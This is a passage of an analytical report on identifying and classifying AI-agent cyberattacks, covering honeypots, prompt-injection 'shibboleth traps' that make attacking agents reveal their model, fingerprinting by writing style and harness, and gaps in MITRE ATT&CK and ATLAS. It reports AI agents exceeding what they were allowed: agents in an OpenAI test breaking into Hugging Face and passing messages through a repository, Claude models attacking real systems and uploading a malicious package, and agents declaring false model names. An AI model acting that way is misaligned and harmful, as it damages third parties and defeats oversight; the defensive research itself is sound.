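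Hugging Face contained the intrusion without knowing any of this. It closed the routes the agents had used, replaced the credentials and rebuilt the affected machines, as it would have done with a criminal. The motive matters more after containment, because the threat of arrest can't deter an agent that is trying to pass a test, and there is nobody to negotiate with. The victim's best hope is to find the organization running the agent and get it to stop.

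Defenders who look for a hostile motive can also relax too soon when they find none. On June 27, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert after detecting probes of many ports on the research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test. They also saw the agents using the software repository as a message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the run. Nobody had a malicious purpose, since the probing came from the company's own experiment, but the staff could infer very little from that about what the agents would do next.

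### Attacks on a supposed simulation

Schneier compares the Hugging Face case with the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that got out of its author's control. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports accidents of a different kind, in which several Anthropic models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests before release. Anthropic and a testing partner had misunderstood each other, and the test environment was still connected to the internet.

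According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the testers told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the models reached real systems. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public collection of Python software. An internal research model attacked other organizations' systems, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website.

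Anthropic's assessment of the incidents describes behavior unlike that of OpenAI's agents. Each incident involved a single instance of Claude, which kept to its assigned exercise, did not try to work with other agents and did not hide evidence. In some cases it tried to stop the task. However, the false instructions only partly explain the incidents. When Anthropic edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging that real harm was now more likely.

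Claude's motive would have been even harder for the victims to guess than the motive in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's agents chose Hugging Face because they expected it to hold something useful. Claude thought it was attacking a practice target, so the real owner's data and business did not affect its choice.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the company's website in four separate runs. Each run involved a single instance with no link to the others, so the testers probably ran the same exercise more than once. In the company's logs, however, the runs could have looked like one determined attacker who kept coming back, which analysts normally take as a sign that the attacker wants something specific from the victim.

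## Identifying the model and software behind an attack

Attribution has traditionally meant working out who ordered an intrusion. When an AI agent carries out the intrusion, defenders can also ask which model chose the steps and which software harness ran them. In a policy report on detecting autonomous attacks, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) list these as separate questions. Researchers call trying to identify the model or harness "fingerprinting".

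Identifying the model can help even when the operator is unknown. A company that hosts the model may have the operator's instructions and can close the account. If several victims find the same rare combination of model and harness, they may be targets of the same campaign. But defenders learn little about the operator from the model, because many people use the same one, including the victim's own staff for legitimate work.

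*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2026) tested how well one model could pass for several groups. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the public ATT&CK profiles of five state-backed groups, one per run, and had it attack practice networks guarded by AI defenders. On a mock business network, 55 to 80 percent of the techniques it used appeared in the profile of the group it was imitating. In eight of the ten runs on that network, it also took over the defenders' management software and used it to control machines, something that was not in any of the profiles.

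An analyst who compared techniques with the profiles might have inferred five groups, while one who noticed the shared habit might have suspected a single model. Both inferences would be unreliable. The profiles of different groups overlap, so a run that fits one may fit another almost as well. All ten runs also took place on the same network, so they may share the habit because that software was an obvious thing to take over there.

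### The first honeypots for agents

A defender has to establish that a model is involved in an attack before asking which model it is. Researchers first built honeypots for agents in late 2024, when Reworr and Volkov started *LLM Agent Honeypot* and Pasquini and colleagues independently developed a system for disrupting AI attackers. Both projects used prompt injection, which means placing instructions in text that a model will read, in the hope that it follows them.

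Reworr and Volkov's decoy servers displayed a request to run a meaningless command. Ordinary bots don't read such text, and a person has little reason to comply. An attacker who complied counted as a potential agent, and one who also replied at machine speed counted as confirmed. The project's paper, its public dashboard and Mittelsteadt and colleagues give these totals:

| Data up to | Attempts recorded | Potential agents | Confirmed agents |
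| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 | 8,130,731 | 8 | Not given |
| December 2025 | 16,629,593 | 14 | 3 |
| Early 2026 | Over 21 million | 14 | 3 |

Between the last two counts, the honeypots recorded over four million more attempts but no new agents. Mittelsteadt and colleagues concluded in May 2026 that autonomous hacking agents were not yet a significant force. The marimo intrusion happened that month, and Sysdig published its account of JADEPUFFER in July, so the honeypot totals were a poor predictor of what followed.

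The decoys had little chance of attracting such attacks because they offered only remote logins, and most of their visitors were probably scanning the internet for easy targets. The timing test can also miss a real agent. In one session, the attacker followed the injected request but often took more than 10 seconds between commands. Reworr and Volkov thought the attacker was probably a person but did not rule out a slow agent.

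Prompt injection is a poor way to identify the model. Pasquini and colleagues used it to ask five recent models for their names in 30 simulated attacks. The agents often responded with empty messages or placeholder names, but they never gave their own. When the researchers instead required the name for entry to the server, the same five models gave their own names in 14 of 15 attacks.

### Shibboleth traps

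Pasquini and colleagues call such a server a shibboleth trap, after the biblical story in which a man's pronunciation of one word reveals who he is. The defender in their study sees only the requests that reach the decoy and any commands that run on it, and cannot question the model.

In one trap, a server offers login keys for electrical substations. The agent first has to name the model it runs on, supposedly so that the server can send that model some work. It then has to write several short documents, such as a log entry, a risk assessment and a plan for undoing the change. After the last document, the server hands over the keys. Another trap imitates an office that reviews technical changes, and similarly asks for a name and documents.

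The declared name is direct evidence of which model was used, but it may be false. The documents are indirect evidence, because the defender has to compare them with documents that known models wrote under similar conditions.

### How much one answer reveals

Some requests separate models better than others. Most agents open a server's front page in much the same way, but if they have to write a paragraph, they will write different ones. Pasquini and colleagues measure this with total variation distance. If two models give answer x with probabilities P(x) and Q(x), the distance between them is

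TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

where the sum runs over all possible answers. The distance is 0 if the two models answer with the same probabilities, and 1 if they never give the same answer. Here is an invented example with three possible answers:

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The differences add up to 1.2, so the distance is 0.6. If both models are equally likely beforehand, a defender who sees one answer and guesses the more likely model will be right (1 + 0.6)/2 = 80% of the time. Three independent answers would raise this to about 91%. But the answers within one attack are not independent. Kimi K3, for instance, wrote documents for one substation and sent them again for the next, changing only the site name.

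The score for a step in a trap, δ, is the average distance over all pairs of different configurations, where a configuration is a particular model in a particular harness. δ can be above zero even when the step cannot distinguish some of the pairs. For example, if a third model answers with the same probabilities as Model 1, the step cannot tell those two apart, but the three pairs have distances of 0.6, 0.6 and 0, so δ is still 0.4.

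Nobody knows the probability of every text a model might write, so the researchers estimated δ. They had an AI system design a trap, let five models attack it, and asked another agent to sort the records by attacker without knowing which attacker produced each one. The system then revised the trap and repeated the test. Those five models were among the 15 in the final test, so the traps may work somewhat less well on models that weren't used to design them.

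### Declared names and writing style

In the main test, 15 models attacked the traps, performing seven kinds of task that ranged from finding weaknesses to stealing data. All but one ran in three different harnesses. The test included few of the most capable proprietary models because they tend to refuse such attacks.

The agents gave many false names without being told to. Of 16,925 declarations, 7,854 named something other than the model that wrote them. Most agents that gave a false name chose a retired model or a placeholder. One agent running on Grok 4.6 sent 123 requests under 69 different spellings of various names and used its own name once.

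Even so, a simple rule works well. It takes the first properly formed name that is not on a list of placeholders and commonly borrowed names. The rule identified the right model in 89% of attacks, compared with 76% for taking whichever name came first. It also worked on the Grok agent, which had begun by calling itself GPT-4o, a name on the list.

If there is no usable name, a classifier looks at the writing. It breaks each document into fragments of two to five characters and gives more weight to fragments that are rare in other documents. It then averages the results into a profile of the attack and picks the model whose known attacks have the most similar profile. The table shows how often each method found the right model:

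| Evidence used | Substation trap | Change-review trap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declared name only | 88% | 90% |
| Writing style only | 36–45% | 51–54% |
| Name, or style if there is no usable name | 90–91% | 92% |

The ranges cover three tests: one under familiar conditions, one with a harness missing from the training data, and one with a kind of task missing from that data. Random guessing among 15 models would be right about 7% of the time, so identifying models by writing style is five to eight times as accurate as chance. But most of the 90 to 92% accuracy comes from agents giving their own names.

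This makes the combined method easy to mislead. When Pasquini and colleagues told six models to give a false name, the agents did so in 92% of attacks, and the accuracy of the declared names fell from 95% to 8%. The combined method's accuracy also fell to 8%, because it accepts any plausible name. The accuracy of identification by writing style fell only slightly, from 81% to 77%.

That 77% comes from a fairly easy test, with six models and a single kind of task that the classifier already knew. Across all 15 models and seven tasks, writing style identified the model in at most 54% of attacks on the same trap. To handle false names, the researchers suggest accepting a name only if they have samples of that model's writing, and going by style otherwise. This raised accuracy in the false-name test from 8% to 79%, but they tried only three false names.

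### Recognizing the harness

The harness has little effect on what the model writes, so defenders need other evidence to identify it. Some harnesses mask passwords before the model receives them. Harnesses also differ in how long they let a slow command run and in whether they run several requests at once or one by one. Pasquini and colleagues built a trap that uses these differences. It poses as a system for updating many machines and contains ordinary-looking steps whose outcome depends partly on the harness.

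Each outcome narrows down the candidates. If one fits only harnesses A and B, and another fits only B and C, the attacker must be using B. The researchers worked out the rules before testing by reading the source code of about 20 harnesses, so they could not have fitted the rules to the test results.

The rules identified the right harness in 92% of attacks across four harnesses, compared with 25% for guessing. A little under half of the attacks contained a clear sign of the harness, and these signs were never wrong. The other correct answers relied on weaker clues that a model's own choices can also produce, such as sending requests one at a time. Most of the failures were short sessions in which the trap collected too little data.

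One of the four results is harder to interpret because Claude Opus 5 ran only in Claude Code and no other model ran there, so the trap may have detected something about the model. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), a study of web-browsing agents, avoids this problem for three open-source agents by running them all on the same model. Any consistent difference between those agents must come from the software around the model. The study could not do this for the agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so it had to treat each as a package of model and software.

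### Attackers who are not on the list

The accuracy figures assume that the attacker is using one of the 15 models. *Known By Their Actions* (2026), another study of browsing agents, calls this closed-set identification. In open-set identification, the classifier can also output "unknown". The study tests this by leaving one agent out of training at a time and checking whether the classifier labels it "unknown".

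Pasquini and colleagues call their style classifier open-set because they can add a new model from a few sample attacks, without retraining. However, the classifier always selects the most similar known model, so it cannot label a model as unknown. Their harness rules can report that a harness is from outside the test.

A closed-set classifier misidentifies every attacker whose model is not on its list. As an invented example, if 40% of attackers use unlisted models and the classifier is right about 90% of the others, it is right about only 0.6 × 90% = 54% of all attackers.

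The Hugging Face intrusion shows how this could happen. An internal OpenAI research model carried out most of it, so no outsider could have collected samples of the model's writing. A classifier of this kind would still have given Hugging Face the name of some other model. A related OpenAI model would have been a useful clue, but a competitor's model would have sent the investigation to the wrong company.

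Agents can also declare the name of a model that is not on the list. In a small trial on the internet, one trap identified an attacker as DeepSeek V4.1 running in DeepSeek Harness, neither of which was in the main test. The model's name almost certainly came from the agent itself, since the classifier had no samples of that model's writing. This is a problem for the proposed remedy against false names, which would have replaced the name with another model's. Field trials will also miss some agents, because agents can sometimes recognize a decoy. *Honeyval* (2026) allows for such recognition by letting agents report a decoy and leave.

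### Similar agents, or similar tests

The commands a model runs can identify it even when it writes no prose. *Trace* (Murali Ediga and Sudipta Chattopadhyay, 2026), which Pasquini and colleagues summarize, identified the right model family in 98% of sessions from the shell commands that penetration-testing agents ran on a honeypot. Guessing at random among its seven models would be right 14% of the time.

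This is much better than the results from writing style, but the test was much narrower. It included only one model per family, and every session used the same scenario and task. A classifier could do well by learning how each model solves that one problem, without learning anything that applies to others. The style classifier gives some idea of this risk, since its accuracy on the substation trap fell from 45% to 36% when it was tested on a new kind of task.

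In *Trace*, models with the same task behaved differently enough to tell apart. But *Stinging the Swarm* (Dell'Omo and Voltani, 2026) found that 2,400 agents behaved almost identically when attacking a simulated controller for water pumps. Such a controller stores settings, such as motor speed, in numbered slots called registers. A guard program blocked harmful changes and quietly moved hostile agents to a copy of the controller, where every change appeared to succeed.

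All 2,400 agents read from the controller before trying to write to it. Of the 21,098 recorded writes, 19,330 (about 92%) carried the same number, the largest a register can hold. Dell'Omo and Voltani present this pattern as the attackers' way of working, which a defender could recognize from the traffic alone.

But the researchers had told every agent to read the first registers and then write maximum values to every register it could reach. The agents were largely following these instructions, and a person given the same ones might have left much the same log. So their uniform behavior is better evidence about this test than about agents in general. All the agents also ran on one model, a version of Llama 3.3 70B with its refusals removed, and attacked one type of simulated device. Dell'Omo and Voltani acknowledge that their results don't support claims about other models.

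The choice of model was at least realistic. *Four ways AI has fundamentally changed the threat landscape in 2026* (Morin, 2026) reports that an attacker used a similarly altered Llama 3.3 70B, running on a victim's server, to build an autonomous attack tool. Real attackers who use the same free model for the same goal could well produce very similar traffic.

The agents also differed in ways that their shared orders did not determine. When they filled in a form about what they had changed, they listed 86 different sets of registers. The researchers had also split the agents into four groups of 600, with different instructions about secrecy. In one group, 8% kept attacking long enough for the guard to move them to the copy, and in another 55% did. A few extra sentences from an operator can evidently make an agent much more or less persistent, so persistence is a poor trait for identifying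 the model.

### Whether the fingerprint changes with the target

Clark argued in May 2026 that "an agent leaves a different fingerprint on every target", because it writes its commands for the system in front of it. This is a good reason to expect exact sequences of commands to vary. But Clark recognized the agent in the marimo intrusion partly by the form of its commands. That form would not help defenders recognize an agent in other intrusions if everything about an agent changed with the target.

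Two months later his colleague Morin described features that Sysdig had found in more than one case, such as code that explains itself. She described them as patterns to hunt for and said they hold "for now". The two claims are compatible if his is about exact commands and hers is about style. Almost any language model could produce the features she described, so they suggest that a model wrote the code but don't show which one.

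Whether a particular model can be recognized from one target to the next is a harder question. The available studies each changed something different:

| Study | What changed | What stayed the same | What recurred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pasquini and colleagues | Harness and task | The trap | Each model's writing style, in part |
| *Trace* | The model | Scenario and task | Each model's choice of commands |
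| Dell'Omo and Voltani | Instructions about secrecy | Model, goal and device | Reading first, and the value written |
| Balassone and colleagues | The group to imitate, and the defender | Attacking model and network | Taking over the management software (8 of 10 runs) |
| Morin | The target | Unknown | Explanations in the code |

Pasquini and colleagues come closest to testing Clark's claim. On the change-review trap, the classifier scored 54% on both familiar tasks and an unfamiliar kind of task, so some of a model's style persists when its goal changes. However, the researchers collected separate writing samples for each trap and did not report whether samples from one trap could identify the same model on another. Sysdig's cases involve different targets, but they come from real attacks, where outsiders can't be certain which model was running.

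A direct test would collect samples from each model on one set of systems and try to recognize the model on systems of another kind. If accuracy fell to the level of guessing, Clark would be right in a stronger sense than his evidence shows. Complete failure is unlikely, at least where the agent has to write prose, because recognition partly succeeded on unfamiliar tasks. This is less certain for shell commands, because the target largely determines which commands make sense.

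A fingerprint that works on many targets can still go out of date. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect the signatures of agents to be harder to establish and shorter-lived than those of conventional attacks, partly because models, harnesses and tools keep changing. An update can change a model's style or a harness's time limits while the operator and goal stay the same. Defenders would then need new samples soon after each release. Until they had them, an attack by the new version could look like the work of a different attacker.

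## What MITRE ATT&CK captures and what it leaves out

Investigators often describe an intrusion in terms of MITRE ATT&CK so that other organizations can compare it with their own records. ATT&CK gives each technique a number, such as T1078 for using valid accounts, and arranges the techniques in a matrix with one column per tactic. An analyst maps an intrusion by coloring the cells for the techniques the intruder used. The map is a good summary of what the intruder did, but it doesn't show timing or how the intruder reacted to results, which are mostly what distinguish AI agents from people.

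### Nine days and nine hours

In this invented example, a person and an agent each break into a company through a web application and steal a customer database. Both use the same eight techniques. The table gives the time from the break-in to the first use of each one:

| Technique | Person | Agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190) | 0 | 0 |
| Network Service Discovery (T1046) | 3 hours | 2 minutes |
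| Credentials In Files (T1552.001) | 1 day | 9 minutes |
| Account Discovery (T1087) | 2 days | 11 minutes |
| Valid Accounts (T1078) | 4 days | 12 minutes |
| Databases (T1213.006) | 6 days | 2 hours |
| Local Data Staging (T1074.001) | 8 days | 5 hours |
| Exfiltration Over Web Service (T1567) | 9 days | 9 hours |

The two maps are identical. Dividing the number of techniques the intrusions share by the number that appear in either one gives a similarity score of 8/8 = 1.

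This happens because the map turns a series of dated events into a set, which has no order or times. Eight techniques, each used once, can occur in 8! = 40,320 different orders, all of which give the same map. The map also leaves out how often each technique was used. If the agent logged in to 40 servers and the person to one, both maps would still have a single colored cell for Valid Accounts.

The difference can determine whether the company prevents the theft. If its security team gets an alert at the break-in and needs 24 hours to investigate and respond, it stops the person eight days before the theft would happen, but it responds to the agent 15 hours after the theft.

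ATT&CK also has entries for some real campaigns. The entry for GTG-1002 includes a sentence or two on how the attackers used each technique. It dates the campaign only to the month, September 2025, so readers can't tell whether it took hours or days.

### What Attack Flow adds

MITRE has a separate format for sequences, called Attack Flow. It comes from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, whose *2025 Impact Report* includes the third version. An analyst draws each of the attacker's actions as a box, labels it with an ATT&CK technique and joins the boxes with arrows. The analyst can also add the machines and accounts involved, conditions such as "the password works", and operators that show whether an action needed all of several earlier steps or just one of them. Each action can have a start and an end time.

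With the times filled in, the flows of the two invented intrusions show that the person takes two days to get from finding accounts to using one, while the agent takes a minute. A flow can also record a reaction to failure. For JADEPUFFER's failed login, an analyst could add a condition with one arrow for success and another for failure, leading to the new version of the account.

Attack Flow can therefore record most of the order and timing that ATT&CK leaves out, provided the times are known. Public reports often omit them. Anthropic published durations for only a few stages of the GTG-1002 campaign, so an outsider could draw the stages in order but would have to leave most of the times blank. An intrusion can also be too large to diagram in full. Nobody could read a flow with a box for each of the 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face case, and grouping them into a few dozen boxes would hide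 the bursts of activity.

A complete flow would still not show whether a person or a model chose the steps. In the marimo intrusion, for example, it would include the long pause and the rapid commands that followed, but analysts could still disagree about whether a model was choosing those commands. An analyst who is sure can write the answer in an action's description, but free text is hard to search or count across hundreds of reports.

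### Anthropic's map of 832 accounts

Anthropic had the same difficulty when it studied real attackers. Between March 2025 and March 2026, the company banned the 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied. Anthropic summarized each account's activity, extracted the techniques from the summary and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. The resulting 13,873 observations covered 482 techniques and sub-techniques and all 14 tactics in that version.

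The median account used 16 techniques. The study recorded 13,873 observations across 832 accounts, an average of 16.7 per account. Because that average is so close to the median, the study probably counted each technique about once per account, however often the account used it. If so, the data, like the colored map, don't show how often an account repeated a technique.

Developing capabilities was the most common activity, followed by disguising files or code (64.7% of accounts), collecting data from compromised machines (55.9%) and disabling or weakening defenses (54.9%). Lateral movement made up 0.7% of the observations, or about 100. These figures describe what attackers asked Claude to help with, so the lateral movement figure would not include an attacker who moved through a network using ordinary tools without asking Claude.

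Attackers' requests shifted somewhat during the year. Between the first and second halves, account discovery rose by 8.9% and automated exfiltration by 6.2%, while developing capabilities fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. Guru and colleagues interpret this as a move toward work inside networks, which seems right, but most attackers still used the model mainly for preparation.

### The risk score

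Guru and colleagues also gave each account a score from 0 to 100, the AI Risk Enablement Score. It has three parts:

| Part | Points | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat | 0–35 | The attacker's intent and technical skill, threat intelligence about the account, and attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How much the model could help with the requested harm, and how risky the interface was |
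| Impact | 0–30 | The actual or potential consequences of the model's part in the operation |

The number of techniques an account used predicted its score poorly (r = 0.27), and technical skill did only slightly better (r = 0.28). Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation each measure has in common with the score, about 7% and 8%. Skill is part of the score, so Guru and colleagues removed it from the score before calculating the second correlation to avoid comparing skill partly with itself.

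The number of techniques attackers used was also only loosely related to their skill. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves of the year, even though the share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% to 56%.

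Using AI for lateral movement was the best single predictor of a high score. The 54 accounts that did so averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Guru and colleagues conclude that an attacker's risk depends more on where in the attack they use AI than on how many techniques they use.

GTG-1002 used 30 techniques across 13 tactics and received the maximum risk score of 100. Dozens of medium-risk accounts had similar profiles, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference in risk to orchestration, meaning that the group's harness let Claude chain techniques together and decide for itself what to probe next. ATT&CK had no category for orchestration, so the data left out the behavior they considered most dangerous, even though all 13,873 observations fitted existing categories.

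### Weaknesses of the score

The scale is a better guide to how Anthropic ranks misuse of its own model than to how dangerous an attacker is, partly because some of the findings may result from how the company built the score.

The clearest example is interface, because the score gives more points for tools that can automate actions, such as Claude Code. Guru and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in risk between users of the chat interface, the programming interface and the agentic tools. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agentic tool adds 10 points and the chat interface adds 4, and that both groups average 47. The chat users then scored six points higher, on average, on everything else. The groups could therefore differ even though their average totals are equal. A better test would remove the interface points before comparing the groups, as Guru and colleagues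 did with technical skill.

The finding on lateral movement may have a similar problem. Guru and colleagues list it among the activities with the highest risk weight for each account in their scoring. If the score gives extra points for these activities, part of the ten-point gap comes from the scoring method itself. There is also little evidence about particular methods of lateral movement, because fewer than 12 accounts used a model for remote services, the standard ways of logging in to another machine.

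Claude graded the attackers' technical skill from their prompts and use of tools. To check how much these grades affected the ranking, Guru and colleagues removed skill from the score. The top six accounts kept their order, and the two rankings of all 832 accounts had a Spearman correlation of 0.96, where 1 means identical rankings. Errors in the skill grades therefore did not greatly affect the ranking, although a close match was likely anyway because the two scores share all their other components. Those components also rely partly on automated classifiers.

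The rise in risk during the year is also hard to interpret. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of it. Better models may explain some of it too, because the vulnerability part of the score depends on what the model can do. The same request from the same attacker might therefore have scored higher in March 2026 than a year earlier.

The choice of accounts could also have weakened the correlations. Unskilled attackers who ask for little of consequence are less likely to be banned, and the study left out accounts with few recorded details. With fewer accounts low in both skill and risk, the two can look less closely related than they are among attackers in general. The study is also limited to a single provider's records and had no way to check which techniques worked on the victims' networks.

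GTG-1002's score is weak evidence about orchestration because none of its three parts measures orchestration separately. The group would have earned many of its points regardless of orchestration, for its government victims and clear intent. If the total is a simple sum, the group also got the maximum score for technical skill. The case still shows that two attackers with similar technique lists can differ greatly, which is enough to establish that the list is incomplete.

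### Two technique lists for one campaign

Guru and colleagues counted 30 techniques for GTG-1002, but MITRE's entry for the campaign lists 26. Four of those 26 are second variants of techniques already on the list, so the count is 22 without them.

Anthropic's list also includes techniques that are missing from MITRE's, such as logging in to other machines through SSH (a standard remote login system), exploiting remote services, and archiving stolen data. MITRE's summary of the campaign mentions lateral movement, but none of its 26 entries belongs to the Lateral Movement tactic. MITRE lists logins to internal systems with stolen credentials under Valid Accounts instead. Lateral movement techniques were the strongest sign of high risk in Anthropic's study, but an analyst searching ATT&CK for campaigns that used them would miss this one, the only campaign that scored 100.

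The two lists can differ without either being wrong, because Anthropic had its own records of the attackers' sessions, while MITRE cites published reports, and many actions fit more than one technique. But a gap of four techniques is as large as the average difference Anthropic found between its least and most skilled attackers. Small differences in technique counts therefore mean little unless the same people mapped the actions in the same way.

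MITRE's entry does record that AI was involved. T1588.007 (Obtain Capabilities: Artificial Intelligence) covers the group's access to Claude Code, and T1683 (Generate Content) covers the documentation that Claude wrote during the attack. Both labels would also apply to a criminal who paid for a chatbot and had it write a phishing email. An analyst who knew about the agent in the invented example could color the cell for T1588.007, but the map still wouldn't show whether the model planned the attack or only proofread a ransom note.

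MITRE describes the orchestration only in the text. According to its summary, people split the attack into separate tasks and agents carried them out "with minimal human involvement". MITRE lists the servers that coordinated the tools under Compromise Infrastructure: Server, a technique for taking over other people's servers, although it says only that the group operated them. It seems to have chosen the closest existing technique for something new.

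### Versions 18 to 20

Version 18 of MITRE ATT&CK, released in October 2025, mainly reorganized the advice for defenders. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS* (2025) describes two additions: detection strategies, which set out a general approach to detecting a technique, and analytics, which turn that approach into specific logic for one type of system. For instance, a single strategy covers attackers who communicate through messaging protocols. Its Windows analytic checks for unusual programs making such connections, while its Linux analytic checks for particular command-line tools.

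MITRE's Lex Crumpton called the new detection strategies "behavior-first", according to Expert Insights' *MITRE Reveals “Detection Overhaul” In ATT&CK v18*. They help detect AI agents to the extent that an agent has to behave like other intruders to carry out a technique. For example, a strategy for detecting an intruder reading passwords from a file applies whether a person or an agent decided to read it.

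Version 19 of ATT&CK came out on April 28, 2026, and split the Defense Evasion tactic in two, increasing the number of tactics from 14 to 15. Stealth covers ways of going unnoticed, and Defense Impairment covers ways of weakening the defenses themselves.

Anthropic's study appeared five weeks after the split but used version 18, so its most common tactic, found in 84.4% of accounts, was Defense Evasion, which no longer exists. Disguised files now come under Stealth. Impair Defenses (T1562), one of the study's most common techniques, became part of Disable or Modify Tools (T1685), as the blog Hermes Codex explains. That technique comes under Defense Impairment. A company that compared its 2025 and 2026 figures without converting them could see one tactic vanish and two appear, even if its attackers' behavior had not changed.

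Version 19 also added techniques involving AI, including Generate Content and Query Public AI Services, and a campaign entry for GTG-1002, according to the security company SCYTHE. So ATT&CK already had an entry for an AI-run intrusion when Anthropic published its complaint in June, but the complaint still applied because the entry had no label for how the agents worked.

### Whether version 20 answers the complaint

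Version 20, released on October 13, 2026, was probably MITRE's first major opportunity to respond. Anthropic had said in June that it was in talks with MITRE about changing the framework. In the release notes, MITRE describes "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" as part of the release's biggest change. The matrix for business networks grew from 222 to 227 techniques and from 475 to 479 sub-techniques.

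Three of the new techniques, listed by Rees, in *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, are:

- Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698), under the Execution tactic
- Direct Prompt Injection (T1699), also under Execution
- Anti-Automation Evasion (T1696), under Stealth, with two sub-techniques.

The other two new sub-techniques belong to Stage Capabilities, which covers setting up tools and other material for an attack, and to Disable or Modify Tools. The Japanese news report *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026) also mentions additions for exfiltrating data through AI agents and for stealing app-specific passwords, which attackers use to bypass multi-factor authentication.

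None of these techniques identifies orchestration. The two prompt injection techniques fall under Execution, the tactic for running an attacker's instructions on a victim's systems, so they mainly concern the victim's own AI. Data theft through AI agents describes how data leaves the network, not who planned the theft. Anti-Automation Evasion refers to automation in general, including fixed scripts. In the invented example, the agent stole a database without touching any of the company's AI systems, so an analyst using version 20 would color the same eight cells as before.

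Version 20 does add a campaign entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. The security company SOCRadar reports that one operator, using AI to do the work of a larger team, targeted at least nine government organizations over several weeks and stole large amounts of data. The attacker also set up a live connection to the tax authority's systems and a way to forge official tax certificates from real government data.

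The number of operators is hard to express in ATT&CK, because a team of ten would produce the same map as one person using the same techniques. The number matters for judging the threat, since many more people could mount such a campaign if it takes only one person.

MITRE already distinguishes the two campaigns informally, calling the GTG-1002 campaign "AI-orchestrated" and the Mexican breach "AI-assisted". This is close to what Anthropic asked for, but the terms appear in a campaign's name and in release notes, so analysts can't use them to label their own cases or to count the campaigns of each kind in a year.

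### What ATLAS covers

MITRE has a second catalog, ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) write in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that ATLAS exists because traditional security models do not fully capture the new ways of attacking these systems. It has the same basic structure as ATT&CK, but its identifiers begin with AML. Its reconnaissance tactic, for example, refers to the matching ATT&CK tactic but covers information about the victim's AI, such as which models the victim uses. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense says a recent project helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and over 20 case studies to ATLAS.

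The ATT&CK and ATLAS catalogs now overlap. ATLAS has an entry for indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001), which MITRE's *Indirect* describes as planted instructions that reach the model through a separate source, such as a website or a database. ATT&CK has had a technique with almost the same name since version 20. A company whose AI assistant obeys a planted instruction could report the incident under either number.

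ATLAS is a poor substitute for a label on orchestration because it covers attacks that target AI systems. An agent that uses a stolen password to enter an ordinary file server isn't attacking an AI system. In Unit 42's ten-hour case, the theft of cloud keys belongs in ATT&CK, while the takeover of the company's AI models is closer to what ATLAS covers. An analyst who used both catalogs would describe the intrusion better, but would still have to note in prose that agents carried out most of it.

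The operators' deception of Claude in the GTG-1002 campaign is harder to classify, because they were misusing an AI system as well as attacking with one. MITRE's summary of the campaign describes the deception, but none of its 26 technique entries do. Direct Prompt Injection might now fit, if MITRE accepts that the manipulated system can belong to the attacker's supplier rather than the victim.

### The dispute over new categories

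Anthropic wants MITRE to add categories that span the existing tactics and cover agentic, autonomous and decision-making behavior. It argues that defenders who rank threats by technique will rank the most dangerous attackers too low if those attackers use ordinary techniques, and that investigators can't compare cases without a common term for orchestration.

Others doubt that attackers' behavior has changed enough to need new terms. According to the program for MITRE's annual conference, *ATT&CKcon 6.0*, Brian Donohue of the security company Red Canary argued in a talk on the "illusion of change" that attackers have mostly used the same few techniques for years while the names of the threats changed. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) explains that MITRE classifies behavior rather than specific tools, and that AI makes attacks faster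 and cheaper without changing the actions themselves. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from research published around the Black Hat security conference in August.

An attack on a water utility in Mexico supports this view. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* describes an attacker with no demonstrated experience of industrial equipment. Within hours of entering the office network, the attacker had used AI to find a possible route to the industrial systems. The AI recommended trying common passwords and then tried them itself, but none worked. WaterISAC, which shares threat information among water utilities, concludes that AI made existing techniques easier to use but had not introduced any new ones "(yet)".

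The two sides partly agree. Anthropic's own data show familiar techniques, and the sceptics accept that attacks have become faster. However, the fact that all 13,873 observations fitted ATT&CK is weaker evidence of the framework's coverage than it seems. Anthropic extracted techniques in order to match them to the framework, so anything that wasn't a technique had little chance of being recorded as an observation.

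The sceptics' strongest point is that many defenses, such as the branch protection in Unit 42's case, work the same way whether the attacker is a human or an AI. Defenders who have to choose should close an exposed login page rather than relabel old incidents.

But a catalog also helps investigators describe and count attacks. Because ATT&CK has no category for agent-run intrusions, nobody can use it to find out whether they are becoming more common, or whether they succeed more often than intrusions by people using the same techniques. Testing the claim that agents use "the same techniques, only faster" also requires a record of which attacks used agents and how long they took.

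A new category would need evidence that analysts can actually get. The behaviors that Anthropic lists differ in this respect:

| Behavior | Known example | Who could observe it |
| --- | --- | --- |
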